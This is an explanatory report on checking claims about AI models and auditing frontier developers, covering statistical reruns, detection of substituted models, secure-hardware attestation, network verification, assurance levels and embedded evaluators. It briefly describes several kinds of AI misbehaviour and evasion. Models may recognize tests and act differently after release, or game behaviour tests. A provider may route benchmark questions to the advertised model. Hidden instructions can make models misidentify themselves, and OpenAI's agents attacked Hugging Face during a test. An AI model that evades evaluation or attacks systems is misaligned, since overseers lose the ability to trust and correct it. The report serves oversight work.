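The clinic can't run a trial every time someone makes a statement about its assistant, but it can have individual statements checked. Suppose the model's developer says that the model gives unsafe medical advice in response to 1 percent of prompts. To verify this, someone would:

1. Make the claim precise. The verifier needs to know which version of the model it covers, with which settings, on what kind of prompts, and what counts as unsafe.
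2. Decide what would refute it. A verifier who picks the limit after seeing the result can explain away almost anything.
3. Get the evidence independently. New prompts and a separate grader are better than the developer's own logs, which contain only what the developer chose to record.
4. Run the test and compare the result with the limit.
5. State the remaining assumptions, such as that patients will get the same model the verifier tested. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list such conditions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

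### Rerunning the evaluation

Suppose the verifier sends the model 300 prompts comparable to the developer's and counts 12 unsafe answers, or 4 percent. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of exactly k failures in n independent prompts is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. With p at 1 percent, the probabilities for 12 or more failures add up to about 0.00006. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 10,000 tests, so the verifier can reject the claim.

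A limit of seven failures would also have been reasonable, since a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent reaches seven only about 3 percent of the time. But a model that fails twice as often as claimed would reach seven only about 39 percent of the time, so a rerun of this size would usually miss that error, though it can expose a large one.

This calculation treats the 1 percent as exact. If the developer estimated it from one failure in 100 prompts, the two results may not conflict. Together they contain 13 failures in 400 prompts. If those failures were spread at random, the developer's 100 prompts would include at most one of them about one time in eight.

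The same model can score differently depending on how it is compressed, prompted and graded, so a result that differs from the developer's doesn't prove that the developer was dishonest. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A compressed copy scored 51.4 percent, or 57.4 percent when the researchers excluded answers that the grading program couldn't read. A less compressed copy scored 58.9 percent, and the published score, from prompts with five worked examples, was 66.7 percent. A claim that the model "scores 67 percent on MMLU" is too vague to refute without these details.

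A verifier also cannot expect a service to return the same text as a local copy of the same model. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 queries to several online services and to their own copies of the same models, with every model set to choose its most likely next word. The outputs from the services never exactly matched those from the local copies. *LLM-42* (2026) traces such differences to rounding. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and that small change can alter which word the model chooses. Verifiers therefore have to compare results statistically. To avoid this, *LLM-42* proposes that the server recalculate each word in a fixed order before releasing it.

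Reruns also fail if the provider recognizes the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that looks for known benchmark questions, answers them with the advertised model and sends everything else to a cheaper one. New prompts prevent this, but the verifier then has to show they are as difficult as the old ones.

### Testing which model is answering

The clinic doesn't know whether the model that passed the test is the one that sorts its messages. A company that resells access to a model can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that substitution was widespread among the unofficial resellers it examined. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

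Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much in verifying which model it is. Cai and colleagues could often make other models identify themselves as Llama by adding a hidden instruction. Questions about a model's size or compression got reliable answers less than 5 percent of the time.

A better approach is to ask the same questions many times and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy. In an invented example, the genuine model labels a certain ambiguous message urgent 70 percent of the time, and a substitute does so 60 percent of the time. The number of answers needed from each side is about

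n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 70 and 60 percent, n is about 353. If the provider substitutes the cheaper model for only a fifth of requests, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, and n rises to about 8,400.

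A test that uses whole texts needs fewer answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the service and from the reference model. They measured how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same word fragment or character. If both sources run the same model, a reply from one should resemble a reply from the other as much as two replies from the same source resemble each other. The test statistic is

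D = (average similarity within the service) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between them).

To find out how large D gets by chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two groups and recalculate D each time. In simulations, the test detected compression and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4 percent.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced text that differed detectably from the output of Meta's published models, and each test cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't show whether compression, a faulty setting or a different model caused the difference. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that the company learned nothing about the study before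 publication.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the same method. It detected compression less than 20 percent of the time in smaller models. It did better with larger ones, but when only a fifth of the replies came from the compressed model, it flagged compression no more often than it would by chance. Benchmarks were no better at detecting compression. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, and its compressed version scored 77.8 percent.

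Newer tests target these weaknesses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt and works with ordinary questions, so a provider is less likely to spot it. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for partial substitution by calculating how likely the claimed model is to write each reply, then counting the replies that remain unusual after adjusting for the service's settings. It uses 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees, but the tester must have a copy of the claimed model.

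A more sensitive test can also wrongly flag honest companies more often. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) can identify substitute models from 250 requests, but it sometimes rejects the genuine model when the provider has only changed the configuration. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in services that write code, where the provider may be entitled to switch reasoning off or add instructions. The tests from Gao and colleagues and from the rank-based study wrongly flagged every honest service that had switched reasoning off.

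When Lu and colleagues first compared their own evidence with one standard setup of the model Qwen3.5-27B, they wrongly accused honest services in 68.6 percent of tests. The rate fell to 1.4 percent when they wrote all nine permitted setups into the claim and rejected it only if none of them could explain the evidence. Collecting more data without changing the claim led to more false accusations, because the tests became more sensitive to harmless differences. Loosening the standard didn't help either, because some permitted changes affected the service's behavior more than some forbidden substitutes did.

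All these tests need a trustworthy reference. For an open-weight model, this is the published weights, but for a closed model it is usually the developer's own service, which a clinic can use to check a reseller but not the developer. However, the clinic could save replies from the week it tested the assistant and compare later replies with them. A significant difference would show that something had changed, though it might be only a setting.

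### Records and proof of what was run

If the provider cooperates, a verifier can check the computation itself. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the verifier use the same random numbers to choose the model's words, so the verifier can replay a request and should get nearly the same text. With only 300 tokens (word fragments) of output, the method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. But the verifier again needs a copy of the model.

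A developer that wants to keep its model secret can publish a *hash* of the model file, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing any part of the model would almost certainly change the hash, so the developer can't later swap in another file and claim it is the old one. A test log that includes the hash shows which model the developer says it tested, but not that the test took place as described.

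Secure hardware can supply that evidence. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor can sign a statement, an *attestation*, about what software is running inside. Schnabl and colleagues use this for audits:

1. The developer and the auditor check the attestation to make sure that the sealed area runs the software they agreed on.
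2. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted.
3. The sealed area runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. A public log stores the statement.
4. When a customer later sends a question, the sealed area confirms that it has loaded the model with that hash and signs the reply.

The developer doesn't have to reveal its model, and the auditor doesn't have to show the developer the test questions. Testers who use the developer's online service do have to send it their questions. A customer can also check that a reply came from the audited model.

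The protection was expensive in the 2025 prototype, which ran on ordinary processors because its secure hardware didn't include graphics chips:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 word fragments | Fragments per second | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed area, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Similar processor, not sealed, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, not sealed, less compressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

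The sealed version therefore cost about 48 times as much as ordinary use on a graphics chip. The paper's text gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of the processor without the seal. Most of the extra cost came from running without a graphics chip. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model on a graphics chip with built-in protection, throughput fell by only 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests, though users waited 16 percent longer for the first word.

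Relying on an attestation also requires trusting the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have broken into such sealed areas before. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers so that users can choose which to trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the test. They would also let a developer audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from the full model. The gap between 51.4 and 58.9 percent suggests that auditing a compressed copy could be misleading, although the two setups differed in more than compression.

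Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the provider proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. The methods have improved, but according to *TensorCommitments* (2026), they still need minutes of computing per query for large language models. Methods that need less computing have other drawbacks; TOPLOC, for example, requires the verifier to have the model and repeat the calculation.

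*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. The provider would first commit to a model, its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing words. The proof would then show that this configuration produced the reply, and that the share of the computation that broke the rules and the share of words that did so were both below published limits. The limits have to allow small deviations because rounding makes exact agreement unrealistic. Even a perfect proof of this kind would not show whether the hidden instructions are sensible or the reply is correct.

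### Proving a property of the network

The methods above establish what someone ran or how often it failed. A mathematical proof can establish that a network never fails within a defined range of inputs. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S, the claim is that

for every x in X, f(x) is not in S.

In a typical example, X contains every version of a photograph in which each pixel is at most one brightness step lighter or darker, and S contains every label except the correct one. There are far too many versions to test one by one.

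Proof tools work with ranges instead. Suppose one part of a network calculates max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must be between 0.5 and 1.1 for every possible input. The tool passes such ranges from layer to layer until it has a range for the final output. If that range contains no unacceptable values, the tool has proved the property.

The ranges can be wider than necessary. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a tool that treats the two terms separately gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting x into two halves narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. More splitting gives tighter ranges, but the number of pieces can grow enormously. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Tools for large networks therefore usually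 allow "unknown" as an answer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools verify neural networks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track.

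| Networks | Adjustable values (parameters) | Tasks | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The difficulty of verification clearly depends on more than a network's size. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks change only one pixel, which leaves a small range of inputs to cover. The transformers are tiny, but they use the same basic design as language models, and the calculations in that design are harder to bound. The designers of the transformer tasks also removed the easiest ones. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has about 2,900 times as many parameters as VGGNet16.

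The sentence classifiers come closest to the clinic's problem. One is meant to recognize when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The property to verify is that the classifier correctly labels every list within a box containing several rewordings of the sentence. The winning tool proved this for 418 boxes and found a violation in the other 662. However, a list inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person would write, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. The clinic would like a proof that the assistant never labels a message about a heart attack as routine, but no one can mathematically define the set of all such messages.

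Proof tools can also be wrong. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported verdicts from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. It recorded none from second-placed Vibecheck, which its makers had written with Claude Code in two months. ACT, which came tenth, reported a proof for all 200 transformer tasks. The competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool finds a violation, and the designers of these tasks had removed any in which a standard attack could find one. A tool that answered "proved" every time could therefore have received the same score. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

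Many verification tools model a network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so a property proved by a very small margin could fail in practice.

### True claims that don't help

A buyer may learn little from a verified claim. Secure hardware could show beyond reasonable doubt that a model scored 95 percent on the bias test BBQ, but the score might reflect reasoning ability more than fairness. Verification does not make a score on an invalid test informative, and an official-looking attestation may lead people to trust that score more.

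Proofs have the same limitation. One image classifier in the competition is meant to resist pixel changes of up to two brightness steps. It labels 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, and for 66.0 percent a tool could prove that the label was correct and that no change of that size would alter it. A version trained to resist changes of up to eight steps labels only 57.2 percent correctly. A buyer who compared only the size of the changes each network resists might choose the one that makes many more mistakes.

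Before commissioning a check, the clinic should therefore ask what it would do differently if the claim were false. If the assistant runs on an unapproved model, the clinic can suspend it. If the model's score on a medical exam is two points lower than advertised, the clinic would probably do nothing, because it never knew how the score related to the assistant's performance on the clinic's own messages.

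Governments could use the same methods to check compliance with international agreements, and Brundage and colleagues list international stability among the reasons for auditing AI companies. Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would have to agree on how to count it, decide what evidence would reveal a violation, and collect that evidence without relying on each other's word. Attested records could show what each computer did without exposing the models. But each country may distrust hardware made by the other, and records from declared computers would not reveal a secret data center. Developers could also learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, in which case the agreement would fail in its purpose even if compliance were fully verified.

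## How an audit reaches its conclusion

An auditor examines whether a company made the claims that matter and whether it follows its own safety rules when no one is checking. Outsiders can't learn either from checking a single claim. How far they can trust the auditor's conclusions depends partly on who made each decision during the audit.

### From criteria to expiry

Brundage and colleagues propose a process for auditing leading AI developers that borrows heavily from accounting. Under their proposal, the company may supply facts and protect its secrets but not steer the conclusion.

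| Stage | What the auditor decides | What the company may influence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Which standards apply and what evidence would meet them | Its own policies and promises, which form part of the criteria |
| Scope | Which risks and systems to examine, and whether to widen the inquiry later | The terms of the contract |
| Access | What the audit needs to see | How the auditor sees it, for instance only on company premises |
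| Evidence | The tests, the measures and the records to sample | Technical help and explanations, but not the tests |
| Judgment | What the evidence adds up to | Nothing |
| Corrections | Which objections to accept | Factual errors, missing context and a written reply |
| Report | The conclusions, and whether the public summary is fair | Which sensitive details to leave out |
| Expiry | The conditions under which the findings hold | Early warning of changes |

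Practice still fell far short of this in early 2026. Most outside evaluators worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing and scope of an evaluation and what became public.

A narrow audit can miss a company's main risk, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope midway. They also want auditors to list in the report anything they left out and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

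Before gathering evidence, the auditor should preregister the questions, measures and pass marks. The company has to promise not to look at the tests, keep them or train on them. To check this, the auditor can plant distinctive "canary" text in the tests and later see whether a new model reproduces it. Some developers already let outsiders choose how to test a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended assessments in which outside teams applied their own methods to early versions of GPT-5.

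At the correction stage, a company may rightly point out that the auditor tested an outdated setting, but it can also use the meeting to press for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose recording the company's replies and sending unresolved disputes to an arbitrator. They also expect companies to fix some problems before the report comes out, so a favorable report doesn't mean the auditor found nothing wrong.

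Findings about an organization's culture and decision-making may stay valid for six months or a year. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring of the deployed system should be continuous. Anthropic's three harmful changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 fell within about six weeks, so a yearly audit could easily have missed all three. Nobody has yet settled how large a change should invalidate a finding.

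### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with *black-box* access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Gray-box* access adds a partial view of how the model reached those outputs, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to other possible words. *White-box* access lets the auditor examine the whole network, including its weights (the values it learned in training) and its internal activity. Brundage and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to information outside the model, namely training data, source code and company records.

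Suppose a model refuses to explain how to break into a hospital's network. A black-box tester sees only the refusal. A gray-box tester might see that the model came close to answering, or that its reasoning mentioned a test. A white-box tester can use the model's internals to search for prompts that get past the refusal, or retrain a copy to see how easily the refusal disappears. Company records might show that a separate filter blocked the request and that the model itself would have answered.

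Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert summarize the reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions shape which ones they try. Without knowing how the model works, they may also attribute an output to the wrong cause.

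Evaluation awareness has strengthened this case. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model capable of deception could recognize a test, appear harmless and behave differently after release. Apollo Research carries out such evaluations and would benefit from better access, though that doesn't undermine the argument. The argument holds only if someone can read a model's internals well enough. Anthropic has found signs of test recognition in model internals, but they don't establish how much behavior changed.

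The labels for an auditor's level of access are often inconsistent or vague. Brundage and colleagues describe the access in their lowest level of audit as black-box, yet it includes written reasoning and word probabilities, which they elsewhere class as gray-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A reader of an audit report learns more from a list of what the auditor saw than from one of these labels.

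### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers have real reasons to hesitate. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defense institute RUSI after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, list seven security risks of letting evaluators in:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with it
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
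- access that stays open after the work ends

The paper recommends giving each evaluator only the access the task requires, for a limited time, and planning as though an intruder will get in. It treats outside access as essential, even though Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

Ordinary measures can provide much of the protection for a company's secrets during an audit. Auditors can work on company premises or on monitored computers that the company issues, and sign agreements that make them liable for leaks. A lead auditor can divide the most sensitive material so that no one on the team sees all of it. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members may study a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give them an unfair advantage.

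The auditor has secrets too, above all the test questions. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that any arrangement has to protect both sides. Audits inside secure hardware, like the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, could protect both. By January 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had tried a system of this kind, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it calls double-blind evaluations. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe the pilot, which relies on cryptographically secure environments, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

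Even full access doesn't settle anything by itself, because the auditor also has to know what a violation would look like and where it would leave a trace. Key AI companies have now committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results useful. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 staff messages and finds no mention of a skipped safety test. That is some evidence that no test was skipped if the company's rules require staff to approve every release in that channel, but very weak evidence if they usually settle such matters by phone.

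### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two degrees of confidence. In a review, which gives *limited assurance*, they mostly ask questions and compare figures, then report that nothing they saw suggests the accounts are wrong. In an audit, which gives *reasonable assurance*, they test the records directly and state that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Auditors have never promised that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the public often believes it does. Accountants call this misunderstanding the "expectations gap".

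Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They equate reasonable assurance with AAL-2 and add two higher levels.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as stated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with the option of turning filters off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, brief red teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible now |
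| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and computing use | Rerunning some of the company's tests, longer red teaming, matching the tested model to the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, study of models' internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
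| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments beginning soon. As a very rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

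The levels differ most in how much dishonesty an audit can withstand. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but takes the company's word for most other things. An AAL-2 auditor can also find carelessness, cherry-picked test results and rules that staff ignore in practice. Both levels are suited to finding honest mistakes, and auditors at both assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

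An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, including major training runs that the company didn't disclose, but could still miss a scheme that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself. AAL-4 is for parties who expect each other to cheat, such as rival states under a treaty. Only an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could defeat an audit at that level.

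An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. Some people wouldn't consider AAL-1 an audit, and Brundage and colleagues concede that it would fall short of some other fields' standards.

Brundage also has a stake in the idea, since he founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes these audits and works on standards for them. AVERI doesn't plan to conduct audits itself, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, whose proposed standard would let insurers take audits into account.

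### The same claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block at least 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and that it releases each version only after testing shows that it meets this threshold. This hypothetical audit uses the methods of AAL-1 and AAL-2.

At AAL-1, the auditor has three weeks. She sends 1,000 requests of her own to the system and gets useful help with three of them. The true failure rate on requests like hers is therefore very probably below 0.8 percent, which supports the 99 percent figure. When she turns off the filter that screens messages, 240 requests succeed, so the figure depends heavily on the filter. To check the release rule, she reads the written policy and interviews the head of safety, who tells her everyone follows it. She reports that she found no evidence against the claim. Brundage and colleagues give an example of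 an AAL-1 conclusion with the same cautious form: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

At AAL-2, she has five months. She reruns part of the company's own test and gets similar results, then confirms that the public product uses the version she tested. The company's records list 40 releases that year, including previews for business partners. She picks ten at random and compares the release dates with the test dates. One preview went out with the filter off, four days before anyone tested it. The 99 percent figure still holds for the public product, but the claim about releases is false. The head of safety hadn't lied, because he believed that the policy covered previews and that the team responsible knew this.

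She was also lucky. If two of the 40 releases broke the rule, a random sample of ten would miss both of them 56 percent of the time:

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56.

Checking all 40 would solve that problem. But if someone had deleted the two releases from the list, she could check the remaining 38 and find nothing wrong. To catch this, she would need a separate record of what the company's computers had been running, which is why AAL-3 includes a full account of computing use.

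### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore stood to lose a lot of money if it upset Enron, and the consulting meant it was auditing work it had helped design. Brundage and colleagues also cite Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as a case of auditors depending too much on large clients. After Enron, the United States limited such conflicts and created a public board to inspect auditors. The board's inspectors have repeatedly criticized audits in which auditors followed procedures without looking for deeper problems.

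These lessons are harder to apply to AI. In other fields, a client becomes a concern when it supplies more than about 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees. A firm that worked only for frontier AI developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent and eleven to stay below 10. There may not be that many frontier developers, so the firm might need other business. Financial auditors can also ask a bank to confirm a client's balance, but no outside institution keeps a record of what a model can do.

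The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the danger of letting companies certify their own products. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing employees acted as the regulator's representatives while still answering to Boeing's managers. In internal surveys, 39 percent of them reported undue pressure and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. A 2020 law restricted self-certification and strengthened whistleblower protections.

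An AI developer's safety staff can face the same pressure before a launch. But Boeing's employees had detailed requirements to certify against, while AI developers write many of their own. An airliner also changes more slowly after approval than an AI system does, and an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Independent certification is only one reason that flying is safe. Airlines and manufacturers must also report accidents and major incidents, and governments pay for a great deal of safety research. AI companies could adopt audits without having most of these other safeguards.

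### When there is no accepted standard

The largest difference is in the criteria. An accountant can consult detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue, but no comparable rules define how safe an AI model must be or how to measure its safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy and specify little about what it must contain. In their own policies, many companies set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about how well their safeguards work.

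For this reason, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about auditing is premature. She is mainly concerned that people could lose control of AI. Companies don't make standardized claims about this risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. A model may do well on tests of its behavior because its training taught it to game them. Even an AAL-4 auditor could then prove that a company ran every test it promised without knowing whether those tests put any upper bound on the risk.

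Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors start by judging companies against their own commitments, existing laws and good practice, and that experts write criteria for the gaps. They want the goals to stay fixed while the methods change with the technology. Overly rigid rules would turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones would let companies shop for a lenient auditor. As one measure of progress, they propose giving different auditors the same evidence and checking whether they agree, since frequent disagreement would mean that a company's result depends on which auditor it hired.

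The gap affects some parts of an audit more than others. Conventional information security has mature standards, so an auditor can already judge much of how a company protects its computers, though less of how it protects the models themselves. The auditor in the example also needs no theory of what makes a model safe to decide whether a release broke the company's own rule. But she would have much less basis for judging whether 99 percent was good enough.

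Cotra argues that standards can't develop while people have to rely on opaque judgments, and she wants the evidence about risk to be public. Brundage and colleagues also favor more openness but think that much of the evidence has to stay confidential, with auditors vouching for it. Publishing some of it could help attackers or spoil the tests. But if only auditors see the evidence, other researchers will find it harder to work out what the standards should be.

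## Who audits AI companies today, on what terms and with what effect

Most outside assessments of the leading AI companies are narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, and typically test one model or review one document. METR, one of the most active assessors, long avoided calling its work "audits". In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had never meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight.

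### Who does the work and who pays

Governments run some of the assessors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. Its job is to give governments evidence about what AI systems can do.

Nonprofits do much of the rest. METR is funded by donations and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it free access to their models. In the six months to August 2026, METR secured about $71 million in commitments. Few assessors are so well funded. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many of them as small organizations that can easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess. Commercial firms also take part, including the consultancy Accenture and Goodfire,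 which studies the internal activity of models.

AI companies have their own reasons to invite outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading developers, says these assessors can provide expertise and extra staff during busy periods of testing. It says a developer's need for outside assessment depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability and what expertise the developer already has. OpenAI sorts its outside testing into three kinds: independent tests of a model, reviews of the company's own methods, and trials in which subject experts try the model on work from their field. Reviewers of the company's methods can find flaws in its reasoning, but they may never run a test themselves.

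Researchers can test public products without a company's invitation, but at some legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that few companies actively protected such work, and proposed "safe harbors", which are promises not to punish people who test a system in good faith.

### The call for evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the resulting models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would give this access whether or not other companies did. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September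 12. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test, done shortly before a model's release, could not have caught this because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends partly on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator who receives only the finished model can't examine. Apollo Research has since become an embedded evaluator, so it benefits from this argument, but the Hugging Face attack is good evidence for it.

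On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published a letter on the terms such evaluators need, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
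3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
4. Companies can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding doesn't dry up because of them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

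The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also people who run or work for evaluators and would gain from better terms. They want conditions like these to become standard and enforceable. As a first step they point to AEF-1, a set of terms for outside evaluations that METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and Transluce (a research nonprofit) have begun to use. They also warn that embedded evaluators should add to public transparency, not replace it.

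### What the companies have set up

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and no equity in the company they evaluate.

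OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organizations, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
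| METR | Misbehavior in one large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed only in preliminary form | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

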